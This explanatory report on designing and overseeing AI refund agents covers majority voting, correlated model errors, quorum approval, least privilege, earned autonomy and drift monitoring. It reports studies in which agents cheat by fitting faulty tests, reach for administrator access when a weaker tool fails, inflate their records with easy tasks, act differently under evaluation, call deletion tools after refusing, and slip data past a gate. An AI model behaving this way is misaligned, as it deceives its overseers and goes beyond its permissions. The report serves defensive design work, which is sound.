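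Voting on every step can greatly reduce the risk. If three independent attempts at a step are each wrong 1% of the time, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and a 100-step task succeeds 97% of the time.

### How much a vote helps

Suppose three agents each decide whether to approve a refund, and each is wrong on 10% of requests. If their errors are independent, the chance that two or three of them are wrong is:

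3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The shop would make 28 wrong decisions in 1,000 requests instead of 100. With more than two possible answers, the error rate would be at most 2.8%, because the wrong answers might differ and split the vote.

Now suppose half of each agent's errors come from one cause, such as an ambiguous sentence in the refund policy, that makes all three fail together on 5% of requests. On the other 95%, each agent errs independently 5.26% of the time, which keeps its overall error rate at 10%. The chance of a wrong majority is then:

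0.05 + 0.95 × (3 × 0.0526² × 0.9474 + 0.0526³) = 0.058

| | Independent errors | Half from a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong majority, three agents | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| Wrong majority, nine agents | 0.09% | 5.0% |
| All three agents agree | 73% | 86% |
| Share of unanimous answers that are wrong | 0.14% | 5.8% |

Adding agents can't bring the error rate below 5% when their errors share a cause. Agents also agree more often when their errors share a cause than when they don't, but their unanimous answers are about 40 times as likely to be wrong. Frequent agreement therefore doesn't show that a panel is working well.

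Voting, like greedy decoding, favours the model's most likely answer, so it does harm when that answer is wrong. In the earlier example of incomplete orders, the model wrongly refused a refund 60% of the time. A vote of three would raise that to 65%, and a vote of nine to 73%.

### Programs that fail together

In engineering, a common-cause failure occurs when one fault defeats several safeguards at once, as can easily happen when the safeguards are identical copies. *GURU* notes that in the digital control systems of nuclear plants, the main common-cause concern is a software fault in every copy, and that the established defence is to design the copies differently.

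In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 programmers at two universities each write a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programmers worked from the same specification without communicating. Knight and Leveson ran the programs on a million random inputs. As Ron, Baudry and Monperrus recount in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), the programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A few kinds of fault, mostly in geometric calculations, caused most of these joint failures. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes the overlap to shared readings of ambiguous specifications, common design strategies and similar reasoning.

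Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with coding agents, using several models and three programming languages. They ran the 48 programs that passed an initial screening on a million inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, though with independent failures the group average would have been less than one. About 68% of the possible groups had no failures at all.

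### A million steps without an error

Voting can work extremely well when errors rarely coincide. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The system used a separate set of calls to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for each move and made every move correctly.

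For each move, the software collected answers until one was *k* votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability *p*, and all wrong votes go to the same alternative, the right answer wins with probability:

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^*k*)

At 99% accuracy, a lead of three votes would give a 34% chance of completing the puzzle without an error, and a lead of four would give 99%. The model's error rate was closer to one in 1,000 on short answers, so a lead of three was enough. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

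Several features of the task made this possible. The model only had to apply a strategy that the researchers gave it. Each call received the current position and the previous move, which kept earlier confusion from building up. Each move had one right answer under the strategy, and software could count votes by looking for exact matches. The moves were also similar enough for the researchers to estimate the error rate on a sample before they paid for the full run.

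Finally, the errors were close to independent. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 steps, no step went wrong both times. In the full run, however, a few steps were hard to settle, including one that took 18 rounds of voting. The researchers discarded overlong and badly formatted answers instead of repairing them. This hardly changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

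A refund decision is harder to divide in this way. Ordinary code can check the date and the price, just as it can solve the puzzle. For the remaining questions, such as who damaged a kettle, there is no reliable strategy to put in the prompt. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish between carrying out a plan and devising one, and their main result concerns only carrying out a plan.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

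Different language models share many of their errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. More accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer when both erred, even if different companies had made them.

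Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel is worth:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the figure above 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all agree on a wrong answer. People also disagree on many of these questions, so the results might be better with clearer ones.

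*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and found that majority votes often did no better than the best model on the panel. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option.

| Test | Best single model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence reasoning, first set (Kohli) | 71.8% | 72.0% |
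| Sentence reasoning, second set (Kohli) | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (Kohli) | 91.2% | 88.7% |
| Colombian law (*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*) | 90.5% | 84.3% |

This comparison is a little unfair to voting, because the researchers identified the best model after seeing the results. An operator would have to test the models first to find the best one.

Voting can't produce the right answer if every model is wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that all 67 models in one test failed on the same 5.2% of mathematics problems. This was more than twice the rate that correlations between pairs of models predicted, although the figure rests on only 17 problems. Relying on correlations between pairs can therefore make a large panel of models look safer than it is.

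Choosing a checker from another company may help less than expected. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two checkers both accept a false claim as:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If one checker wrongly accepts 10% of false claims (*p*₁) and another accepts 5% (*p*₂), both accept 0.5% of false claims when their errors are independent. A correlation (*ρ*) of 0.26 between their errors raises this to 2.2%, and the maximum is 5%.

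The researchers tested pairs of models by reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When the researchers read the verdicts another way, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A checker's accuracy matters as well as its model family, and a shop should measure the effect of both on its own cases.

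Repeated sampling from one model has the same weakness. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed sets of 50 answers to graduate science questions. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question matched, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. Newer models would get more of these questions right, but the result shows how consistently a model can repeat a mistake. Agreement was a better guide to correctness for a smaller model, and on mathematics problems with numerical answers.

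### A quorum for infrastructure changes

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a system in which several models must certify a change to cloud infrastructure before it takes effect. In one example, an agent needs disk space and decides to delete a folder called "active", which it assumes holds backups in progress. The folder actually holds the only usable restore points. The agent has permission to delete it, so a permissions check would allow the deletion.

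The system handles a proposed change in six steps:

1. The agent submits the change with the evidence it has gathered.
2. Software scores the possible consequences. It uses the largest danger, such as irreversibility or exposure of sensitive data, and raises the score if the evidence is thin.
3. The software selects two, four or seven assessors, with more for riskier changes. They come from different model families and have different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator.
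4. Each assessor votes in isolation and signs its vote. It has no power to make the change itself.
5. The weighted approvals must reach a threshold that rises with the risk. A confident refusal from an assessor in a critical role blocks the change.
6. A separate gate confirms that the right assessors voted on this exact change, evidence and system state, and only then carries it out.

He and Yu tested the system on synthetic scenarios, with these results:

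| Method | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes refused |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The proposing agent reviews its own change | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Quorum of one compact model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Diverse quorum | 0.3% | 3.1% |

Diversity probably helps less than the table suggests, because the one-model quorum used only a compact model while the diverse quorum also had larger ones. When the researchers removed the diversity requirements from the full system, it approved 6.9% of unsafe changes. In a simulation where the assessors' errors were fully correlated, it approved 8.4%.

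If the gate is the only route to the infrastructure and the signing keys are safe, the system guarantees that no change can take effect without valid votes from the assessors that the rules selected. It does not guarantee that an approved change is safe, as He and Yu acknowledge. They measured the 0.3% on scenarios they wrote and labelled, and an operator would have to measure it again after changing the model or prompt. An agent that keeps resubmitting a bad proposal also gets more chances to have it approved, as it does when it retries against one gate. The selection rules limit correlations between pairs of assessors but can miss the larger joint failures that Chen found.

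### Agents that can see one another's work

Agents that start out independent can lose that independence by reading each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. Vaid told them not to write code to fit the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna.

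When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 4% cheated when the record held only honest work, and 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Rejecting cheats gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw those cheats in the record also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

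Some agents cheated without an example to copy. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Of 68 team agents that had an empty record and were not told this, 4 cheated.

Warnings from honest agents worked best before a cheat had been accepted. In one experiment with unlabelled work, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a cheat. One warning reduced this to 12, and a second reduced it to two. Once the record had marked a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only programming problems, so the rates may not carry over to refunds.

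The findings still matter for any vote among agents, because copying can remove the benefit of comparing answers. Suppose three refund agents answer in turn, and the second and third copy the first. The majority is wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single agent, and every decision is unanimous. The shop should collect all the answers before any agent can see another's, as the quorum system does.

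Shared case notes carry a similar risk. If a note shows that one agent paid without a photograph and the system accepted it, other agents could treat that as a precedent. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. It is not yet known whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the cheating from spreading.

### Acting on disagreement

If two agents give different answers to a yes-or-no question, at least one is wrong. The shop can therefore pay or refuse automatically when three agents agree, and send the other requests to staff. If each agent were wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, staff would receive 270 of the 1,000 daily requests, and one wrong decision would go through without review. If half of each agent's errors had a cause that affected all three, staff would receive only 142 requests, and 50 wrong decisions would go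 through.

Disagreement between agents is most useful when they answer separately and the question has a definite answer. If a customer's message is ambiguous, a split vote may just mean that the agent should ask the customer what they want.

Agreement is weak evidence when the agents rely on the same information. Nine models would probably all approve the refund for the box of stones, because each would read the same "parcel received" entry. Weighing the parcel would be more useful than asking a tenth model, because it would provide new information.

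Gorbett and colleagues offer an easy way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The shop could ask two models, in separate questions, whether a parcel arrived complete and whether it arrived incomplete. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error. The test misses models that consistently give the same wrong answer, so staff would also need to check a random sample of unanimous decisions against the facts. If they checked 300 and found no errors, the shop could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such decisions were wrong.

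## How much authority should an agent have, and what should change it?

Some of an agent's wrong decisions will get past even the most careful operator, and the agent's authority determines how much harm those decisions can do. The usual starting point is least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the permissions its task needs. This is hard to apply to agents because they are useful partly for finding solutions nobody planned, so developers are tempted to give them many tools at the start.

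*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* applies least privilege to tools and their arguments, and also to the data a tool returns and the permissions an agent passes to a sub-agent (a helper that takes on part of the task). The refund agent needs only the last four digits of a card to confirm it with a customer, so the lookup tool shouldn't return the whole number. A sub-agent that examines photographs of damaged goods doesn't need the payment tool.

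The operator has to remove permissions an agent doesn't need, because agents don't reliably leave them unused. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested whether agents choose a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do. This was common among mainstream models, and more common after the weaker tool temporarily failed. Prompt instructions helped only a little after such failures, but training the models to prefer weaker tools helped substantially. If the shop's lookup tool timed out, an agent that also had an administrator's password might use the password instead.

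An operator can combine several kinds of limit. The figures here are invented:

| Limit | Applied to the refund agent | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | It can look up only the current customer's orders | Leaks of other customers' data |
| Spending limit | £100 an order and £15,000 a day in total | The cost of one mistake, and of many |
| Rate limit | At most £2,000 in any 60 minutes | Losses before staff notice |
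| Sandbox (an isolated environment) | It opens attachments on a machine with no network or passwords | Damage from a malicious file |
| Expiry | Permission to refund an order covers one payment and lapses after 15 minutes | Use of an outdated approval |
| Reversibility | Up to £150 for a voucher that staff can cancel, but £100 for a card payment | Losses that nobody can undo |

Suppose the agent normally pays 400 refunds a day averaging £30, or £12,000 in total. If customers shared wording that tricked it into paying, the daily limit would reduce the maximum loss from £100,000 to £15,000. If staff took an hour to notice and stop the payments, the loss would be at most £2,000. The limits would also delay honest customers' refunds on unusually busy days, such as those after Christmas.

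*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, recommends stricter controls on tasks whose effects nobody can undo. Drafting an email is reversible, but sending it is not. An operator can sometimes make an action more reversible by delaying it. If the shop held each card payment for an hour, staff could cancel it during that time.

Permissions should expire because circumstances can change between approval and action. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, cites an example from OWASP, a software security organisation. A purchasing agent gets approval for an order, the user lowers the spending limit, and the agent completes the order with the old approval. Shajari proposes numbering each version of an agent's authority and attaching the current number to every approval. If the shop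 cut the refund limit from £100 to £20 while an £80 refund was in a queue, the gate would refuse the payment because the approval carried an old number.

### How agents earn more authority

An operator often can't tell in advance how much authority an agent can handle. Under earned autonomy, the agent starts with little authority and gains more as its record improves. AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes one implementation built from the company's own products, but reports no results.

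The system scores an agent from 0 to 100 over its last 50 actions. Accuracy counts for 25% of the score, safety, consistency and compliance for 20% each, and efficiency for 15%. The score determines the agent's tier:

| Tier | Score | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Probation | 0–40 | Read and list only |
| Supervised | 41–70 | Write as well, with a person approving high-risk actions |
| Trusted | 71–90 | Execute and modify, with a review of anomalies |
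| Autonomous | 91–100 | Full access, with an audit only afterwards |

Every agent starts on probation, however well it did in tests. To enter a higher tier, it must score at least five points above the bottom of that tier for a whole window. It loses the tier when its score falls to the bottom, and the five-point gap keeps it from switching back and forth between tiers. The system also demotes an agent immediately if its safety score falls below a separate floor.

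That floor is necessary because an agent can have a high overall score despite a serious weakness. The percentage of proposed actions that staff reject limits the safety score, so an agent with 20% rejected can score at most 80 for safety. With perfect scores elsewhere, its total would be 96, just enough to enter the top tier, and it could qualify for full access unless the floor was above 80.

Other published schemes, such as the Agentic Trust Framework, also promote agents through levels, and some are stricter about promotion. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) sets autonomy separately for each skill, so the refund agent could refund undelivered parcels on its own and still need approval for damage claims. Promotion requires both evidence and a person's recorded approval, while demotion is automatic. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a person must approve each action even at the top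 level.

A rule that raises authority slowly and cuts it immediately can miss a gradual decline. Shihab and colleagues simulated a policy that lowered an agent's authority only when its readiness score fell by more than 0.10 in one step. After a sudden collapse, this policy cut authority at once, two steps sooner than a policy that waited for three bad readings in a row. When the researchers spread the same decline over 5 to 20 steps, the first policy left authority too high for 15.9 to 18.9 of the 20 steps they measured, compared with about 10 for the slower policy. The shop could reduce this problem by also setting a minimum score for each level of authority.

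### How much evidence a promotion needs

Suppose each run fails independently with probability *p*. The chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, the shop needs a record that an agent with a 1% failure rate would have at most a 5% chance of achieving:

0.99^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

The shop therefore needs 299 runs without a failure. If it accepts a record with one failure, it needs more:

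| Failure rate below | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.2% | 1,497 | About 2,370 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

A window of 50 actions is far too short to support such claims. If each refund takes four actions, the window covers about 12 refunds. Even if all 12 are correct, they support only the claim that the failure rate is below 22%, and 24 correct refunds would lower that limit to 12%.

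The shop can use the size of the refund to decide how much evidence it needs. With a £20 limit and a 1% failure rate, the expected loss is at most 20p a refund. To keep it at 20p with a £100 limit, the failure rate must be below 0.2%, and showing this takes 1,497 runs without a failure. If each run cost £4 in staff time to check, the evidence would cost about £6,000.

A good agent can easily fail such a test. One that fails in 0.1% of runs has a 74% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure, but only a 22% chance of completing 1,497. The shop may therefore prefer a longer test that allows a few failures, provided it sets the length and the number of failures allowed in advance.

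Promoting an agent as soon as it reaches 299 successes in a row would not give the same assurance, because the agent can start a new streak after every failure. An agent with a 1% failure rate would reach that streak after about 1,900 runs on average, which is two days of requests at the shop. Even an agent with a 2% failure rate would reach it in about three weeks on average.

### When a clean record misleads

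The calculation applies only to the agent that made the runs, so a new model needs a new record. *Soei* (2026) describes a system that grants coding agents autonomy separately for each class of task and withdraws it automatically if, for example, a model upgrade worsens an agent's results.

A good record on easy cases is also weak evidence about hard ones. If 5% of requests concern incomplete orders, a sample of 299 contains about 15 of them. If the agent gets all 15 right, that is evidence only that its failure rate on such requests is below 18%. A perfect record on £20 refunds doesn't show how the agent handles £100 claims, which are more tempting to fraudsters. The shop could have the agent propose larger refunds, leave the decisions to staff, and use only those proposals to judge whether to raise the agent's limit.

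The runs may not be independent either. If the 299 requests were 30 groups of about ten near-identical messages, they might provide little more evidence than 30 runs, which would support a failure rate below 9.5%. And if staff found only half of the wrong refunds, 299 apparent successes would support a failure rate below 2%, not 1%.

The agent may also influence its own record. Tomašev and colleagues note that an agent can improve its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Without intending to deceive, the refund agent could do much the same by passing every difficult request to staff. An agent that writes its own tests or reports its own outcomes has even more influence. Shajari adds that an agent able to recognise an evaluation may behave differently in ordinary use, so even genuine, recent evidence can overstate its reliability. Having staff check live refunds at random would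 help with most of these problems, but not if the model changed afterwards.

### A ceiling that the record cannot raise

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, allow for misleading records by separating the authority an agent can earn from the most it can ever have. The user's grant fixes three things: a ceiling *B*, which is a set of permitted effects; the authority the agent starts with; and a transition envelope, which lists the kinds of change that the grant survives. At time *t*, the active authority is:

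*P*ₜ = *P*ₜᵖʳᵒᵖ ∩ *B*

*P*ₜᵖʳᵒᵖ is the authority that the surrounding software proposes. Intersecting it with the ceiling removes anything outside the ceiling. The software may reduce authority at any time, but it needs evidence to increase authority or to exchange one permission for another, such as giving up refunds above £50 for the power to send replacement goods. Only a new grant from the user can change the ceiling.

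Suppose the shop starts the agent with a £20 refund limit and will raise it to at most £100. To keep the expected loss at 20p a refund, the shop requires 748 correct proposals before raising the limit to £50 and 1,497 before raising it to £100. Staff check these proposals, which are all for amounts between the current limit and the next one.

| Event | Proposed limit | Active limit |
|---|---|---|
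| The shop issues the grant | £20 | £20 |
| Staff check 748 proposals of £20–£50 and find no errors | £50 | £50 |
| Staff check 1,497 proposals of £50–£100 and find no errors | £100 | £100 |
| The good record continues | £150 | £100 |
| Staff find a wrongful £90 refund | £20 | £20 |
| The provider replaces the model, a change outside the envelope | £20 | None: the grant is suspended |

The last row shows why the envelope is separate from the ceiling. A £20 refund is well within the ceiling, but the agent is no longer the one the shop approved, so staff would handle refunds until the shop issued a new grant.

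An agent's authority tends to rise gradually to the maximum allowed and stay there, because earlier evidence remains on file. Zhang and Zhang therefore recommend removing permissions that the agent hasn't used for some time. If the refund agent paid nothing above £50 for a month, its limit could return to £50 until it earned the increase again.

### The non-amplification theorem

Zhang and Zhang prove that changes to an agent cannot extend its effects beyond the ceilings that the user issued. For an action *a*ₜ in state *S*ₜ, the proof is a chain in which each set contains the one before it:

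Eff(*S*ₜ, *a*ₜ) ⊆ Req(*a*ₜ) ⊆ *P*ₜ ⊆ *B*

1. Eff is the set of effects that the action actually has, and Req is the set that the gate has checked. The theorem assumes that the action does nothing beyond what the gate has checked.
2. The gate allows the action only if the requested effects are within the active authority.
3. The intersection keeps the active authority within the ceiling.
4. Every protected effect has to pass through the gate, so the chain covers all of them.

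The theorem also assumes that the agent cannot alter the gate and that a sub-agent never gets more authority than its parent. If the refund agent could edit the file that stores the £100 limit, the proof would no longer apply.

The first step can fail even when the gate follows its rules. In an example from Zhang and Zhang, a coding agent has permission to run tests on its own machine. Its software loads a new tool with network access but doesn't notify the gate. The agent then runs the tests with their output directed to an outside server, and the gate allows this because it looks like an ordinary test. Similarly, if the shop's payment provider began adding return postage to refunds, a request for £100 might pay out £105.

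The theorem limits the kinds of effect an agent can have but doesn't guarantee that those effects are right, so an agent could still issue a wrongful £90 refund within its ceiling. Zhang and Zhang's more detailed version of a grant also limits how many actions the agent can take.

A low current limit offers little protection if the agent can produce the evidence for raising it. Suppose the limit is £20 now but can rise to £100. An attacker who controls the agent could have it build a good record and then use the full £100, so only the £100 limit is guaranteed to hold against that attacker. For a stronger guarantee, an increase must depend on something the agent can't supply, such as a staff signature or an independent test.

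### When the agent or its surroundings change

Zhang and Zhang group the changes that can make a grant out of date into six overlapping classes. Applied to the refund agent, they look like this:

| Class | Example | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Control state | A new model, new instructions or new saved memories | Test again, and continue only if the grant covers the change |
| Capability | A tool for bank transfers | Recalculate authority, and request a new grant if needed |
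| Delegation | A sub-agent that assesses photographs | Give it only what that subtask needs |
| Task or phase | The agent moves from preparing a refund to paying it | Require separate permission for the payment |
| Trust context | Text from a customer's email becomes a saved rule | Record its source and review it before large payments |
| Enforcement | A change to the gate, logs or approval rules | Stop until someone with higher authority approves it |

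A grant that ended after every change would constantly interrupt the agent, while one that ended only when the agent gained new tools would miss most of these classes of change. Zhang and Zhang haven't measured how often such changes cause harm, and they offer no general method for setting the ceiling. If a provider changed a hosted model without telling the shop, the shop wouldn't know that the grant should end.

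Shajari also keeps authority under a fixed ceiling, but recalculates it from the evidence that still applies. A test of last year's model remains valid evidence about that model, but it doesn't support trust in this year's. Evidence can also stop applying even when the agent hasn't changed. If the refund agent earned its record while deliveries were running normally, a courier strike could bring many claims of a kind it had rarely handled. The shop might lower the agent's limit to £20 until the strike ended.

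Shajari tested the idea on a simulated trading agent with a ceiling of $30,000 an order and a working limit of $10,000. When the market entered conditions that the evidence didn't cover, the system cut the limit to $1,000 and allowed the agent only to propose simulated trades for human approval. It restored the original authority when normal conditions returned. Under a more tolerant policy, the system cut the limit to $5,000 on the same evidence and left live trading on. In another test, the gate blocked an order approved before a cut in authority from reaching the simulated broker. These were scripted tests in which Shajari supplied the change of conditions, so they show that the rules work as designed but don't show whether the system would detect a real change in time.

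The two designs respond differently if the provider replaces the refund agent's model. Zhang and Zhang's design suspends the grant if the change is outside its envelope. Shajari's system could remove the agent's permission to pay refunds but let it keep looking up orders. This would interrupt less work, but the shop would need an accurate record of which permissions depend on which evidence. Suspension is easier to get right, so it is the better default for payments.

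Tomašev and colleagues consider a different setting, in which agents hire one another through open markets. New agents face mandatory oversight and limits on the value of their transactions, while those with good reputations work with little intervention. If an agent's reputation drops suddenly, the system cancels its permissions along the whole chain of delegation. No agent has a fixed ceiling on its authority, but some checks, such as those on financial transactions, apply regardless of reputation. The paper proposes these rules but does not test them.

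### Should a proven agent lose its ceiling?

The main argument for removing a ceiling is cost. Suppose the shop gets 30 refund requests a day above £100, averaging £200, and having staff check each one costs £4, or £120 a day in total. An agent with an error rate of 0.1% on these requests would lose about £6 a day, and even at 1% it would lose only £60. A low ceiling may also protect less than it seems to, because people who receive too many approval requests may start approving them without a proper look, as Tomašev and colleagues warn.

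These savings depend on the error rate staying the same, and a clean record doesn't guarantee that it will after an update or an attack. Without a ceiling, one manipulated payment of £10,000 would cancel nearly three months of savings. The comparison with a trusted employee is also imperfect. Shajari points out that professional duties and the risk of losing a job or reputation restrain employees but have no direct equivalent for agents.

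A ladder of authority levels with no limit at the top also weakens the guarantee at every lower level. Zhang and Zhang show that if an agent can produce all the evidence needed for promotion, the guarantee depends on the highest level it can reach, not the level it currently holds. AWS's tiers end in full access, so this would apply to them to the extent that an agent could earn its own promotion. The agent doesn't control all the evidence, however, because staff rejections and planted test cases also affect its score.

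A manager could review the evidence and issue a new grant that raises the ceiling from £100 to £300. Zhang and Zhang object only to letting the agent's record raise it automatically. If the new ceiling covered 28 of the 30 larger requests each day, staff would handle the other two, at a cost of £8. Removing the ceiling would save at most another £8 a day and expose the shop to a much larger loss. On these figures, the shop should raise the ceiling but not remove it.

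### Safe permissions that combine into unsafe ones

Even under a ceiling, an agent can do harm by combining two permitted steps, such as changing a customer's card details and then refunding the new card. An agent with one tool that reads files and another that sends data over the network can leak confidential files. Each effect is within the ceiling, so the non-amplification theorem doesn't rule this out. Zhang and Zhang describe a similar problem with changes to an agent, where adding a software package and then editing a setting might together open a route to the network, even though the grant permits each change. They regard this as the main open problem in their model.

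The permissions can also belong to different agents. Suppose one of the shop's agents records returned parcels and another refunds them. The first cannot pay anyone, but a customer who tricks it into recording a false return can get up to £100 from the second. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes analysing permissions across an organisation's agents before deployment, to find combinations that need an approval step or narrower access.

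No program can work out every effect of every combination of permissions, because some permissions let an agent run its own code. Software can only estimate these effects, and if it estimates cautiously, it will sometimes block harmless combinations. An agent's good record doesn't show that a combination is safe either, since the agent may have used two permissions safely for months without ever using them together. With 12 permissions, the shop has 66 pairs to consider, and a thirteenth adds 12 more. Before each promotion, the shop should check what the new permission makes possible when combined with those that this agent and the others already have.

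## How can monitoring tell a real change from ordinary variation?

An agent is given authority based on its record of past runs, and that record becomes misleading if the agent's behaviour changes. A monitor has to distinguish such a change from the ordinary differences between runs. Suppose the refund agent wrongly pays 1% of its 1,000 daily requests, an average of 10 wrong payments a day. If the errors are independent, chance alone will produce 14 or more on about one day in seven, but 25 or more on less than one day in 20,000. After a day with 25, the shop can safely conclude that something has changed. Smaller changes take longer to confirm, and the agent keeps working in the meantime.

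### What to record

Staff can detect a change only in something the shop has logged. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for retesting agents after an update, describes a run as a series of steps, each with an action, a tool, an output and a cost. The refund agent's log should also include the arguments of each call, the final outcome and any later correction, such as a reversed payment. It should record the versions of the model, instructions, tools and refund policy too, because a change in any of them can cause drift. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) gives user feedback as another possible cause.

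The baseline has to be a distribution over many runs. Suppose a shop's agent handles 1,000 normal refunds a day, of which 60% take one order lookup, 30% take two, 9% take three and 1% take four or more. If the shop used a single one-lookup run as its baseline, 400 of those refunds would look abnormal. Compared with the whole distribution, one run with four or more lookups is unremarkable, since about 10 occur every day, but 60 in a day would be a clear change.

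Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes software that builds a baseline from the tools an agent uses across many test requests. If a weather agent normally calls its weather service but answers one request from general knowledge, the missing call stands out even though the answer reads well. The method works less well for agents with dozens of tools, because the test requests may never trigger the rarely used ones.

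Detailed records can also make testing cheaper. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a ten-point fall in the success rate from passes and failures alone takes about 100 runs per scenario. At $5–15 for a complex run, testing 50 scenarios would cost $25,000–75,000. Bhardwaj's alternative condenses each run's steps into a short list of numbers, called a fingerprint, and compares the fingerprints before and after an update. In experiments where pass-or-fail results had no chance of detecting a change, this method had an 86% chance. A changed fingerprint doesn't necessarily mean the agent is worse, so someone still has to check whether the new behaviour does harm.

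### Actions, runs and populations

A monitor can examine one action, one whole run or many runs together. A £95 refund to the card on file looks normal as a single action. If the agent paid it before checking the customer's identity, the monitor has to examine the whole run to see that the steps were out of order. If the shop normally pays five £95 refunds a day and suddenly pays 40, the change may be visible only in the daily count, because each run may look normal on its own.

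Rules about the order of steps suit runtime verification, in which software checks a sequence of events against a formal specification. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs from the AgentDojo benchmark through an existing verification program. They wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before a type of risky action, such as a payment or a deletion. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks, but also 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). In banking tasks, they flagged 97.4% of attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs, because a banking agent's ordinary work is to make payments.

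Much of this imprecision arose because the logs contained no approvals, so the rules flagged every risky action, even those someone would have approved. Timing also limited the rules' usefulness. They fired before the final harmful call in 52.4% of successful attacks, and only at that call in another 17.7%.

A log with more history allows better rules, but an attacker may be able to write to it. One rule checks where a payment's details came from. Kekatos and colleagues found that a single planted line defeated a simple version of this check on 94–99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. When they tied each detail to the lookup that had produced it, the attack stopped working, without reducing detection or adding false alarms. The refund agent's gate already works this way, since it reads card numbers only from the shop's own records.

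*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* reports a small experiment on failures that a monitor would miss if it read only the agent's messages. Seven older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each attempted four tasks using tools to read files, write files and run code. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete a patient's record "just for fun". Six of the seven models refused in words, but four of those six called tools anyway. The researchers counted any tool call as a violation, even one that only read the file, but at least one agent tried to run code that would delete the record.

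The study also looked for runs with three or more identical tool calls in a row, which a simple counter would catch. GPT-4o repeated calls this way on all three unethical tasks. Llama 3.1 did so even on the harmless task, which was to calculate an average profit. In one recorded run of that task, the agent found the right answer early and then recalculated it until it reached the ten-turn limit.

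Each model ran each task only once, at temperature zero, so the results can't show whether a failure was typical or due to chance. The paper uses "safety drift" to mean a slide from refusal to action within one run, and the experiment did not test whether behaviour changes over weeks. The researchers also replayed the failed runs through a proposed check on whether each action fits what the agent has said. In every run that slid from refusal to action, the check raised a flag before the agent changed anything, but the researchers haven't tried it on a live agent.

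### False alarms when harm is rare

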